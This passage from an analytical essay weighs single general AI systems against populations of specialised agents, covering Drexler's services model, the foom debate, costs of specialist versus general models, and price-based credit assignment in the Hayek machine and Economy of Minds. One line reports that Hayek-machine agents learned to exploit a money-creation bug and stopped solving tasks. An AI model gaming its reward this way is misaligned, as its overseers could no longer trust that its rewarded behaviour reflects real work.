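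A narrow communication channel may even be useful. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by Neil Lawrence that people form abstractions, and detailed ideas of what others are thinking, because they can communicate only a small part of what they think. A machine with far more bandwidth might never need to form them. Models seem to pick up many human abstractions from human text, but nobody knows whether that is enough.

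### Holding the whole problem in one place

Some work is hard to divide. Ngo gives the example of writing his own critique of Drexler. He needed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas throughout. That impression came from conversations, essays and a lot of background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. One service might interpret Drexler's ideas and another might write essays, but it is hard to say what the first would send to the second.

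Ngo claims that a system able to write such an essay would be much worse if people had to specify, or even understand, what each part did than if it learned its own structure. His claim allows for separate parts, but Drexler's model requires services with known jobs. Without that requirement, as Ngo observes, we could call each lobe of the brain a service, and the model would rule nothing out.

An orchestrator also needs a broad understanding of the world to combine services for a new task, and it has to follow its plan until the task is done. An orchestrator that could do this for every task would closely resemble the single general system that the services were supposed to make unnecessary. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the orchestrator out of limited services too, in which case they disagree only about how well it would compete.

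In one simple scheme, a planner thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and an executor reads the plan and carries out the next step. Neither works for long at a time, but by taking turns they could keep a project going for years. Only the written plan contains the whole problem. This should work for building a warehouse, but it is less clear that it would work for Ngo's essay, because an impression that changes with every paragraph is hard to write down.

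A single agent has much the same difficulty on long tasks. A model's context window is the text it can take into account at once. When a task outgrows the window, the agent typically summarises what has happened so far and continues from the summary, which carries about as little information as messages between two agents would. Genewein and colleagues suggest that dividing the work among agents could get round limited context windows, since each agent can hold a different part of the problem. The argument from integration is therefore stronger for a subtle essay that fits in one window than for a project that lasts several years, although people usually apply it to long tasks.

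Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019), which discusses Drexler's report, raises the problem of tasks with few precedents, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. A narrow service would have hardly any examples to train on, whereas people can use common sense built up from thousands of unrelated subjects. Drexler agrees that such tasks need wide knowledge, reasoning across many fields and the ability to learn on the fly, but he says that a system with these abilities would still be providing a service and need not be an agent with aims of its own. He may be right about the aims, but one model that can reason across every field and learn new ones is a single general system whether or not it has aims, so his reply concedes much of the argument about generality.

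If services became comprehensive, a single general agent might follow very quickly, because someone could connect a planning service to an executor, and the executor to the internet. In 2019 Drexler expected a delay, because he thought AGI agents would need conceptual breakthroughs that services would not. In 2023 he wrote that language models might have made general agents easier to build than he had thought.

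Ngo and Drexler disagree less about the order of events than this suggests. Ngo is broadly sympathetic to the claim that services will be able to replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before any single system is superhuman at nearly everything. For example, a program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do. Ngo expects that the first strongly superhuman general system will probably be a unified agent, and that such agents would eventually overtake any collection of services. Both forecasts could come true, because they concern different levels of ability.

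### Whether the generality was there before the group

Most of today's agent groups run on a single backbone model, with different instructions and tools for each agent. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) asks whether such groups need to be groups at all. It includes a proof that one agent, playing each role in turn, can reproduce the group's behaviour under three conditions:

- A tool always has the same effect when it receives the same input.
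- The choice of which role acts next depends only on the history that the agents can see and on what the tools return.
- The model picks its words by a fixed rule, or the group and the single agent use the same random numbers.

The proof goes step by step. Both arrangements start by giving the same model the same instructions and text, so each possible first message has the same probability in both. Whichever message appears, the two histories still match, so the same reasoning applies to the second step and every step after it. For the financial report, one model could receive the searcher's instructions, then the parser's, then the programmer's, all in one conversation.

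The single agent can also use less computation, because it stores its processing of text it has already read (in what engineers call the KV cache). Suppose a job has ten steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens to its history. If a new agent takes over at every step and reads the whole history, the agents read 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens in total. One agent that keeps its cache reads 10,000. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* reports that one agent performed about as well as groups built on the same model in tests on seven benchmarks, mostly with the small model GPT-4o-mini.

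The proof is a serious problem for the claim that today's agent groups are early patchworks. If one model can play all the parts, the group has no kind of ability that the model lacks. Genewein and colleagues reach a similar view without the proof. They say that specialisation in present collectives is often superficial, and that much of the gain comes from agents working in parallel.

But the single agent in the proof is given the roles, instructions and rule for who acts next from the group it imitates, and somebody had to work those out. The proof therefore shows that one model can carry out a division of labour, but not whether it would have found that division unaided. A hundred agents working in parallel may also finish in a day what would take one agent months. And the proof fails if one agent holds data that the others may not see, because a single conversation would put all the agents'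 data in one place.

It also doesn't cover groups with different backbone models. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* says this is because different models can't share stored text, but a simpler reason is that one model would give different answers from another. In a small trial, a single model did match one automatically designed group that mixed GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. One such group is little evidence either way, and the paper calls truly mixed groups a promising direction. Prior generality is therefore a strong objection to most of the groups built so far, but a weak one to the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues predict, in which the members would differ in what they know and can access.

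### General systems first, collectives afterwards

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a possibility between these two views, in which individual systems become general first and large numbers of them then organise into far more capable groups. They define AGI as a system roughly as capable as a median person at most mental tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), by their definition, must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of that time.

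Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which can be combined. These are larger models with more data and computation, new kinds of algorithm, AI that improves AI research, and the formation of groups of agents. A group might be a fully automated corporation whose goals and beliefs differ from those of its members, an economy of agents that uses auctions and prices, or a centrally directed mass of copies. People need layers of management partly because a chief executive can't talk to every employee, but an AGI chief executive more or less could. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the best form of organisation to depend on the task, and don't assume it will be a market.

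They also consider the case where individual systems stop improving at about human level. They roughly estimate that cheaper hardware (1.5 times a year), growing investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times) together multiply the useful computation available by about ten each year. At that rate, an organisation that could run a thousand AGIs could run a million three years later. These could divide up large problems as companies and research fields do, and the group might become superhuman even if no member were a genius. As the group grew, specialists could free resources for more members and new specialities. They illustrate the benefit of specialisation with Einstein, who could hardly have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food.

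Miller and Drexler's analogy with a boxed civilisation of people, which was poor evidence about a society of narrow programs, is much better evidence about a society of AGIs. Ngo points out that people, our one example of general intelligence, can each pursue open-ended goals.

Adding more members to a group would not remove every limit, though. Genewein and colleagues discuss the possibility that models trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones from raw observation. They doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to relativity, yet they suggest that collectives might still reach superintelligence even if individual models can't get past this limit. That seems right for problems that can be split into parts and solved with existing concepts, but it is much less convincing for relativity, since a million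 copies of the pre-Newtonian model would all lack the same concepts. They leave open which kinds of task groups can do, and whether groups of near-identical models gain anything beyond speed.

People who hold the intermediate view agree with the single-system side that generality comes first in individual systems, and that most specialisation among agents today is shallow. They also agree with the population side that a group can do what none of its members could do alone, and that progress might continue through better organisation even if no individual model improved. They don't accept that narrow specialists are enough to produce AGI, or that the most capable system has to be one mind.

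A patchwork of specialised agents and a collective of AGIs could look much the same from outside, since both would accept any human task and divide the work internally. One could tell them apart by giving a single member the full range of tasks and the same tools. An AGI from the collective would complete them, slowly, while a specialist from the patchwork would fail at most of them. Which kind appears first depends on whether developers can fill the remaining gaps in one model's abilities before a network of specialists covers them, which depends partly on how much it costs to fill them.

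## Whether specialists stay competitive with general models

A system of specialised agents needs specialists that somebody will pay for. If a general model can do a specialist's job as well for less money, buyers will switch to it, and the specialist will never combine with others. Whether this happens depends largely on how AI improves. Many firms can lead in something if progress in law, chemistry and accounting takes separate work in each field, but if one discovery brings progress in all of them, the company that makes it can take everyone else's customers.

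### Many small innovations or a few decisive ones

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects an argument about this question between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They began the argument on a blog in 2008. "Foom" means a burst of progress, over weeks or even hours, that leaves one AI system far ahead of everything else.

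Hanson thought foom unlikely. He thought a system's basic design matters less than its accumulated knowledge and special-purpose parts, which he expected many companies to build and sell to one another. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2016), he compared intelligence to the world economy, where Google's advances in software gave it a large lead in its own industry but didn't allow it to outcompete firms in every other industry. He also appealed to the history of innovation, saying in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that most innovation consists of many small advances, with a few bigger ones occasionally.

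Yudkowsky expected a few insights about architecture to matter far more. His main example was humans, who seem to have some design improvement over chimpanzees that helps with almost everything. Hanson replied that this looked like a one-time gain from being able to pass knowledge on through culture.

The argument resumed in 2017 over AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using human games, and was superhuman after three days. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky pointed out that DeepMind got a better player after discarding centuries of human knowledge about Go. DeepMind also needed no market of suppliers. Hanson answered that researchers had found one more simple, general tool, like linear regression before it, and that most software still needs complicated combinations of such tools. Go is also an unusually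 favourable case because a program can play millions of games against itself and get a definite result from each, which is possible for very little office work.

Language models don't fit either forecast well. Hanson had admired Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. Language models instead learn a huge range of skills from general text, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But they need enormous amounts of computation and human writing, both of which he had expected to matter less. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which sounds closer to Hanson's forecast.

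Altman's remark shows that the innovations can be small even when the product is general. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) similarly separates lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks. Innovation is lumpy if a few big steps account for most of it, and tasks are lumpy if one system can do a large bundle of them much more efficiently than several systems could. The lumpiness of tasks matters more for the survival of specialists, because a laboratory can put a thousand small improvements into one model.

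Hanson doubts that tasks are very lumpy, and he argues from the size of firms. Most scholars now think Marx was wrong to expect each industry to end up with one giant monopolist. Firms do some work themselves and buy the rest, for much the same reasons that Coase gave. The comparison with firms is a useful warning against assuming that bigger is better. But large firms struggle partly because coordination gets harder as they grow, whereas a model that has learned some law doesn't have to manage a legal department.

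### What one general system would save

One critic of Drexler's services model used invented numbers to illustrate the savings from a general system. In the example, automating any single task separately costs $1 trillion, while a developer could instead spend $999 billion on a general system and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. The last column below adds a case where separate automation is much cheaper. All figures are in billions of dollars.

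| Number of tasks | Separately, at 1,000 each | General system, plus 1 each | Separately, at 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,001 | 20 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,009 | 100 |
| 111 | 111,000 | 1,110 | 1,110 |
| 500 | 500,000 | 1,499 | 5,000 |

By the critic's numbers, a general system costs the same as specialists for one task, about half as much for two, and about a tenth as much for ten. Economists call this an economy of scope. A petrol station, for example, can sell snacks cheaply because it already has the building.

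Let F be the cost of the general system, a the cost of adapting it to a task, and s the cost of automating a task separately. For n tasks, the general system is cheaper when F + na < ns, which means

n > F / (s − a).

If building a specialist costs $10 billion per task, specialists are cheaper than the general system for up to 110 tasks. At $2 billion, they are cheaper for up to 998. Below $1 billion, they are cheaper for any number of tasks, because adapting the general system to a new task costs more than building another specialist.

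The comparison changes once somebody has built the general system. The $999 billion has already been spent, so a firm with one new task can pay $10 billion for a specialist or $1 billion to adapt the general system. A specialist that would have been the better investment beforehand may now have no buyers. But the general system's owner wants to recover its investment and could charge nearly $10 billion before the firm would choose a specialist instead, so specialists may stay competitive where the owner sets a high price.

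The example also doesn't specify what the $1 billion is spent on. If it pays for changing the model's weights, the result is a specialist made from a general model. In that case, the arithmetic is an argument against training every specialist from scratch, but hardly one against using specialists. The critic expected specialisation to persist because general models cost more to run. A developer would adapt a general model to a job and then shrink it as far as the job allowed. A model that translates could be shrunk a lot, while one that does a chief executive's job might not be shrinkable at all.

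A specialist that costs less to run than a general model must do enough jobs to recover what it cost to make. If it cost $50,000 to make and saves one cent per job, it pays for itself after five million jobs. Specialists therefore have their best chance of competing in work that is done very often.

### BloombergGPT

In 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg trained an expensive specialist model, BloombergGPT, largely on financial documents. The language model has 50 billion parameters (weights). The Decoder reported that Bloomberg collected 363 billion tokens of financial documents and 345 billion tokens of general text, and used 569 billion of these tokens for training. The model beat the open general models of the time at financial tasks.

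A few months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared it with GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built for finance. The paper also includes results from much smaller models that other researchers had trained for one task each. The scores below are out of 100, and GPT-4's score on each task is its best in the comparison.

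| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment in financial news and posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Identifying how two named things are related | no result | 46.9 | 56.3 |
| Answering a series of questions about company figures | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

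GPT-4 did best on tasks that needed reasoning, although human experts still beat it on the last task, scoring 89.4. The small models did best at picking out and labelling pieces of text. BloombergGPT, a specialist in a whole industry, beat GPT-4 only at finding names, where a far simpler statistical model beat both. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have won simply because it was larger. If so, a larger BloombergGPT might have kept up, but Bloomberg would have had to pay for it out of one industry's revenue.

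The simple model's success at finding names also depended heavily on its training data. It scored 82.7 after training on other financial agreements, but the same kind of model scored 17.2 after training on general text. A narrow specialist can be excellent and very cheap as long as the documents it handles resemble its training data.

In some jobs, a general model's breadth is a disadvantage. A model that has read news from after a given year can't be fairly tested on predicting that year's share prices. The University of Manchester's *Can domain-specific large language models (LLMs) outperform general-purpose LLMs* (2025) describes an analysis in which Eghbal Rahimikia and Felix Drinkall address this problem and find that models built for finance can forecast stock returns better than general ones. A better general model wouldn't remove that advantage if it had read even more news from after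 the period being forecast.

### Price and accuracy in 2026

By 2026 the argument for specialists was mostly that they were cheaper. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, cites estimates by Belcak and colleagues that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimate that small models could handle 40 to 70 per cent of the calls that three open agent frameworks make to large ones. Many of an agent's steps are routine, such as filling in a request to one tool in a fixed format. *Exstill* also cites an 8-billion-parameter model, trained to choose among more than ten thousand tools, that outperformed a model fifty times its size on a tool-use benchmark.

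A small model may need no special training to match a larger one on short jobs. *AgentFloor* (2026) compares GPT-5 with gemma4:26b, a small open model, on 30 tool-use tasks. Each completed about 60 per cent of its attempts. GPT-5 cost 3.27 cents per completed task at posted prices, while the small model cost 0.22 cents on a desktop computer, about 15 times less. On a rented data-centre chip, the small model was only about 3 times cheaper. GPT-5 was no longer OpenAI's best model by 2026.

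The gap is wider on harder tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) tests models on two sets of tasks that they carry out by typing commands into a terminal. Every model scored lower on the second set, which has longer and more realistic workflows, and the small models' scores fell most. Tmax-9B, which has about 9 billion parameters, completed 55.1 per cent of the 100 tasks in the first set at the first attempt, but only 31.5 per cent of the harder set. Another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 42.0 to 21.6 per cent.

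On medical questions, spending more soon brings little extra accuracy. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares the accuracy and price of twelve models. As the price rose from 5 to 27 cents per thousand questions, the best available accuracy rose by 22 points, but the next sevenfold increase in price added only 1.5 points. GPT-5.6 Luna was one point more accurate than DeepSeek V4 Flash but cost about ten times as much, at $3.29 per thousand correct answers against $0.32. The difference of roughly three dollars buys about ten more correct answers in every thousand. A hospital would readily pay that, while a company sorting millions of customer messages might not. Most of the smaller models remained well below human experts.

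Developers had trained few of these small models for the job in question, but a small model trained for a narrow task can match frontier models at it. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports this for relation extraction, such as working out from a sentence that one person is another's sister. Its smallest practical model has 360 million parameters and takes about an eighth of a second per extraction on an ordinary processor. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) reports a more mixed result for detecting anxiety in social media posts. A tuned model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.812, just above GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.806 but below Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.846.

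A specialist system may save very little money compared with a general model. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) presents a small medical system that costs 0.72 cents a case, compared with 1.28 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.10 cents for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A clinic with 10,000 cases a year would save $56 over Gemini or $38 over Claude. That would hardly pay for an hour of a doctor's time, though the paper calls the difference material. If building and checking such a system cost $50,000, the saving over Gemini would take about nine million cases to cover that. Keeping patients' records on the clinic's own computers seems a much better reason to use it.

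### Different weights or different instructions

Much of the evidence for cheap specialists is about cheap general models. DeepSeek V4 Flash and gemma4:26b can attempt the same range of tasks as larger models, though they do many of them less well, and nobody has specialised them for one kind of work. A market full of such models would offer a range of prices and quality, but little of the variety in skills that a patchwork of specialists needs.

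An agent can specialise through its weights, as the model for extracting relations does, or only through its instructions and tools. A fair comparison should give the general model the same tools as the specialist and some worked examples. In the financial tests, GPT-4 scored 36.1 at finding names when it had only instructions, and 56.7 when its prompt also contained 20 examples. That was within about four points of BloombergGPT, which was trained on hundreds of billions of financial tokens and scored 60.8, also with 20 examples. GPT-4 was still far below the model trained for the task, which scored 82.7. Many comparisons published in 2026 still give the frontier model only instructions, which favours the specialist.

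Tuning can leave most of a model unchanged. The anxiety detector used LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, so its developers had to supply only the part specific to the job. Similarly, adaptation in the critic's example cost a thousandth as much as the general system. Most specialists made this way will be built from a few general models, because few firms can afford to train those, so many specialists are likely to share mistakes.

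Better general models also affect the two kinds of specialist differently. When one comes out, someone who has tuned an older model must tune and test the new one, or hope that the old one is still good enough. An agent that specialises through prompts and tools can switch to the new model and keep doing the same job, so it should survive improvements in general models quite easily. The drawback for the patchwork hypothesis is that such agents also add the least, since the general model could do the same job itself if it had the same tools and data.

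### Routing between models

Tomašev and colleagues expect progress to look more like building routers, programs that send each job to a suitable model, than like building one model that can do everything. A router is useful only if different models are best at different things. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares frontier models across several categories of task and finds that, in the summer of 2026, none led in all of them.

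The differences come partly from what developers chose to train for. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, optimised its K3 model for coding agents and openly aimed its training at benchmarks of agents' work. But a lead can be brief. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, where the previous record was 7.8 per cent, so a router tuned a month earlier would have sent those puzzles to a weaker model.

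*From BERT to Frontier Agents* also calculates how much an ideal router would gain by choosing the best model for each category. A router with only two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, captured the whole gain on those tests. A router that instead chose the cheapest model within one point of the best needed two models, both general, and saved just 5 per cent of the cost.

This only weakly supports a network of many specialists, though the comparison didn't include narrow models such as the relation extractor. It also used benchmark scores, and a firm whose work is mostly one routine job could save far more by sending that job to a small model.

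Specialists also compete with the cheaper models that frontier laboratories sell. On CursorBench, a benchmark of agents' work, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came within half a per cent of the best score of the company's Claude Fable 5, at half the cost per task. A specialist that cost 40 per cent less than Fable 5 would still be more expensive than Opus 5, which the buyer could also use for everything else.

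### What single models still can't do

If specialists can't reliably win on price, they may still win by doing work that general models can't. Tomašev and colleagues assume there is plenty of such work, because single models have uneven abilities and fail at long tasks. The claim about long tasks is the weaker one. They gave a figure of three hours for most models, but a patchwork of specialists has to compete with the best general model, and METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours.

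That figure is imprecise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, which is wide because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Even the bottom of that range is well above three hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the same kind of data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with task length. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems, and that difficulty climbs steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes the recent gains more impressive than the early ones.

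METR's measure also requires success only half the time, on tasks that a program can usually mark. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this overstates what the models can do. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that the research tasks AI can handle there are messier and much shorter than METR's. The length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. These data depend on which jobs people choose to hand over, but they are closer to what an employer would want to know.

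The premise that models' abilities are uneven has held up better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

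In late 2026, the clearest gaps in single models were in judging what is worth doing and whether it has been done well. They also struggled with messy work where a 50% failure rate is unacceptable, and they still couldn't reliably keep learning on the job. These gaps are hard for specialists to fill. People can tune a small model on thousands of correctly labelled names, but research directions, like the twenty-year drug programmes, provide few finished examples to learn from. Training by trial and error is also hard here, because it needs a quick way to tell success from failure.

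Specialists can still offer private records, an instrument or a very low price for one routine job, but they can't easily offer better judgement than the general models they are derived from. If a population of agents is to have better judgement, it will probably have to come from how the agents deal with one another, for instance from the prices they pay for each other's work.

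## Whether prices can teach a population of agents

Prices can improve a population's judgement only if they reward the agents whose work led to good results. This is difficult when results arrive late. If a client rejects a financial report, the mistake may have been made by the agent that wrote it, or by another agent that ran a search twenty steps earlier. Working out which agent was responsible is called the credit assignment problem. AI researchers have studied it at least since Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, where an early move could decide a game that ended much later.

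In a trading ecology, the client's money passes back from buyer to seller through everyone who helped to earn it, so nobody has to grade each step separately. Grading the steps would require people to know what a good step looks like.

### The bucket brigade

*Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes such a scheme for programs built from many small rules. Each rule has a condition, an action and a number called its strength, which works like wealth. Rules whose conditions hold make bids, and only the highest bidders act. A rule that acts pays its bid to the rules whose earlier actions satisfied its condition. Rules that are active when the program succeeds receive a payment from outside the program.

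Suppose three agents, A, B and C, act one after another. They bid 2, 5 and 8, and the finished job earns a reward of 10. A has no predecessor, so it pays the system.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 from B | 3 |
| B | 5 | 8 from C | 3 |
| C | 8 | 10 as the reward | 2 |

A makes a profit although it never receives any of the reward directly, and nobody has to keep a record of the whole sequence. The three gains add up to 8, the reward minus the 2 that A paid at the start. An agent loses money if the next bid (or the reward) is lower than its own, so bids have to rise along the chain for everyone to profit.

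In Holland's scheme a rule bids a fraction of its strength, so a profitable rule bids more next time. If the reward stayed at 10, all three bids would climb towards 10 and the profits would shrink to zero. Each bid would then be a good estimate of what the job was worth at that stage.

Now suppose the reward drops to 0. A, B and C start with strengths of 20, 50 and 80, each bids a tenth of its strength, and no other agent competes for any of the three steps. In the first round, C pays B 8 and receives nothing, while A and B still gain 3 each from a job that is now worthless. Because C is poorer, it bids less in the next round, which reduces B's income.

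| Round | A bids | B bids | C bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 14 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

B first loses money in round 5, when it pays 5.6 and receives 5.2. A keeps gaining until round 14, and by then its bid has more than doubled. The loss reaches the agent that started the chain, but slowly.

Rewards are also slow to reach early steps. Holland notes that a reward takes about n repetitions to reach a rule n steps before the end, so the first step of a hundred-step job receives nothing until the job has succeeded about a hundred times. He suggested shortening the path with general rules that stay active throughout a plan. A "going home" rule, for example, is active both when you leave work and when you arrive home. It receives the reward on arrival and passes some of it to the rule that starts the journey the next time you set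 out. The system must still discover a rule that recognises the whole plan. *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System* likewise warns that the bucket brigade may not reinforce long sequences enough, and proposes arranging rules in a hierarchy to keep every chain short.

The scheme also lets specialists and generalists coexist, because more specific rules bid higher, other things being equal. Suppose a general parser handles most company filings but fails on those of insurers. A parser made for insurers will outbid it on those filings. Both benefit, since the specialist wins the work and the general parser avoids paying for jobs it would have failed.

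The weak point of Holland's systems is how they share reward. Many rules can be active at once, and the active rules split any reward equally. A rule can therefore make money by being active at the right moment, even if its action does harm. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, call this a tragedy of the commons and blame it for such systems' failure to sustain chains of more than a few rules.

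### The Hayek machine

Baum's Hayek machine corrects this with three principles. Everything of value has an owner, agents trade only voluntarily, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. The machine satisfies the first principle by auctioning the whole world to one agent at a time, and only the owner may act on the world or collect its reward. The owner can keep the world by outbidding everyone else, at no cost, because it pays itself.

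If agents accept only profitable trades under these rules, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing what the population earns from the world. Without the rules, an agent can profit by taking money from the others. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum wants an agent's price to become an estimate of the future reward from using it, the agent with the highest estimate to act next, and a newcomer to enter only if it has greater expected utility than its direct competitors.

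The agents in Baum and Durdanovic's version are short programs, and the first ones are random code. In each auction, every agent simulates its own actions, estimates the value of the resulting state, and bids that amount if it can afford to. An agent with more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself, gives it capital, and takes about a tenth of the copy's profits. Agents pay a small tax on the computation they use. The machine removes any agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

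The main test was a block-stacking puzzle with four stacks. The first is a pattern, and the other three hold the same coloured blocks in a random arrangement. The program earns nothing until it has copied the pattern onto the second stack, moving one block at a time, and declared that it has finished. For a pattern of 200 blocks in three colours, it may use up to about 3,170 actions.

In the best run, the machine solved almost 90 per cent of 200-block problems after about a week of learning on a computer of the time. Hundreds of agents acted in turn on each problem. Other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried could not solve problems with more than about eight blocks, even in an easier version where the program didn't have to recognise that it had finished.

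The agents also developed a division of labour. A few, which Baum and Durdanovic call cleaners, removed wrong blocks from the second stack. About a thousand stackers each tried a different way of adding correct blocks, and the stacker that could add the most made the highest bid. When no stacker could improve the result, an agent called a closer won the auction and declared the job finished. Nobody had designed these roles, so this was an ecology of agents in a fairly strict sense, although a very narrow one.

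The 200-block result relied on human help, since the programmers supplied a function that counts the correct blocks. Without it, the machine worked out an approximate count and solved problems of about 50 blocks. After the programmers added an instruction that chooses at random between two pieces of code, the machine discovered the exact count. But its own counting code ran so slowly that after a week the machine could reliably solve only 20-block problems.

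Baum and Durdanovic also tested the effect of breaking the principles. When they let agents win auctions with a probability proportional to their bids, as some researchers had recommended, the machine never solved more than six blocks. When agents could create money, sometimes because of a bug, they learned to do that and stopped solving problems. When the tax was too high, the population collapsed into more or less random agents. These controls are good evidence that the agents were learning from the payments, and that small changes to the rules can stop this learning.

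### Where it stalled

The machine learned to solve 80 per cent of Rubik's cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40 per cent of those scrambled with 30. When it started from thoroughly scrambled cubes and had to fix the pieces in a set order, it got about ten right. Baum and Durdanovic tried several programming languages, rewards and training schemes, but progress always stopped after a few days.

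Their explanation is that as more of the cube becomes correct, improving it without undoing earlier work takes longer and longer sequences of moves. Half of such a sequence is usually useless, so no agent can earn money by discovering it in stages. Random mutation has to produce the whole sequence at once, which becomes exponentially less likely as the sequence grows.

Baum and Durdanovic had hoped to speed up the search by paying agents that created other good agents. After a week, a version with such creators did 30 to 50 per cent better than a control in which the machine replaced their creations with random mutants. But the creators used so much computation that the system did no better than the simpler one without them. On the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour, the machine solved 15 of the 40 puzzles at least once, but never more than nine in a single run. Each kind of puzzle also needed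 its own instructions and training. They left open whether an economy could apply what it had learned from one kind of puzzle to another.

The Hayek machine therefore gives narrow support to the idea that a group can acquire skills. Its prices could divide a reward among hundreds of useful programs, but they couldn't produce the next one when mutation failed to find it. A language model might be much better than mutation at finding new programs, since it can read a record of what went wrong and write a sensible change.

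### An economy of prompts

*Economy of Minds* tries this. Each agent has a prompt that describes when it should act, a second prompt that describes what it should do, a fixed bid and some wealth. All the agents in a population run on the same language model, whose weights never change. Training works as follows:

1. At each step, the model reads every agent's wake-up condition and decides whether it applies to the current state of the job.
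2. Among the agents whose conditions apply, the one with the highest bid acts.
3. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first agent pays the system, and the last one collects the reward for the result.
4. Agents pay rent at intervals, so those that rarely act gradually run out of money.
5. Bankrupt agents leave. The model then writes prompts for new agents, either by varying a rich agent's prompt or by amending a failed agent's prompt to correct its mistakes.

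The first time a newcomer could act, it bids slightly more than the highest competing bid, and its bid never changes afterwards. This guarantees the newcomer at least one trial. If existing agents bid 4 and 6 for a step, the newcomer might bid 6.1. If the step is worth 10, the newcomer makes a profit of 3.9, grows rich and becomes a parent. Its offspring might then bid 6.2 and take over its work. The winning bid keeps rising until an agent bids more than 10, loses money and eventually goes bankrupt.

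Fixed bids can thus approach the value of a step, but in increments of 0.1 this would take about 40 successful newcomers. The population that learned financial research trained on only 30 tasks, so its bids may never have come close to that value. *Economy of Minds* reports that this rule still worked better than giving every agent the same constant bid, letting the language model choose bids, or making bids proportional to wealth. Baum had earlier found that adaptable bids could cause speculative bubbles.

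Fixed bids also change how losses spread between agents. If the reward in the earlier example fell to 0, C would keep paying B 8 until C went bankrupt, and B would lose its buyer only then. When an agent goes bankrupt during a task, the system removes it, restores the other agents' wealth to what it was before the task, and tries again, so B wouldn't keep what C paid it during that task.

### Results on five tasks

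Most of the tests compare deliberately limited agents with an unrestricted agent on the same model. In financial research, for example, each limited agent could use only one tool, while the unrestricted agent could use all four. The third column gives the results of the comparison methods.

| Task | Test set | Comparison | Economy, mean | Economy, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH), Llama-3.1-8B | size not stated | unrestricted agent 51.9% | 43.9% | 57.0% |
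| Financial research | 20 tasks | unrestricted agent 45.0%; debate 50.0%; GEA 50.0% | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Scientific research | 20 tasks | GEA 1.8% mean, 5.0% best | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Chip design, energy × time (lower is better) | 24 calculations | unrestricted agent 43.1; DOSA 80.2 | 39.3 over the 24 | not given |
| Cost of moving data between clouds (lower is better) | 5 scenarios | OpenEvolve 930; best of 30 untrained groups 999 | 673 over 3 attempts | 657 |

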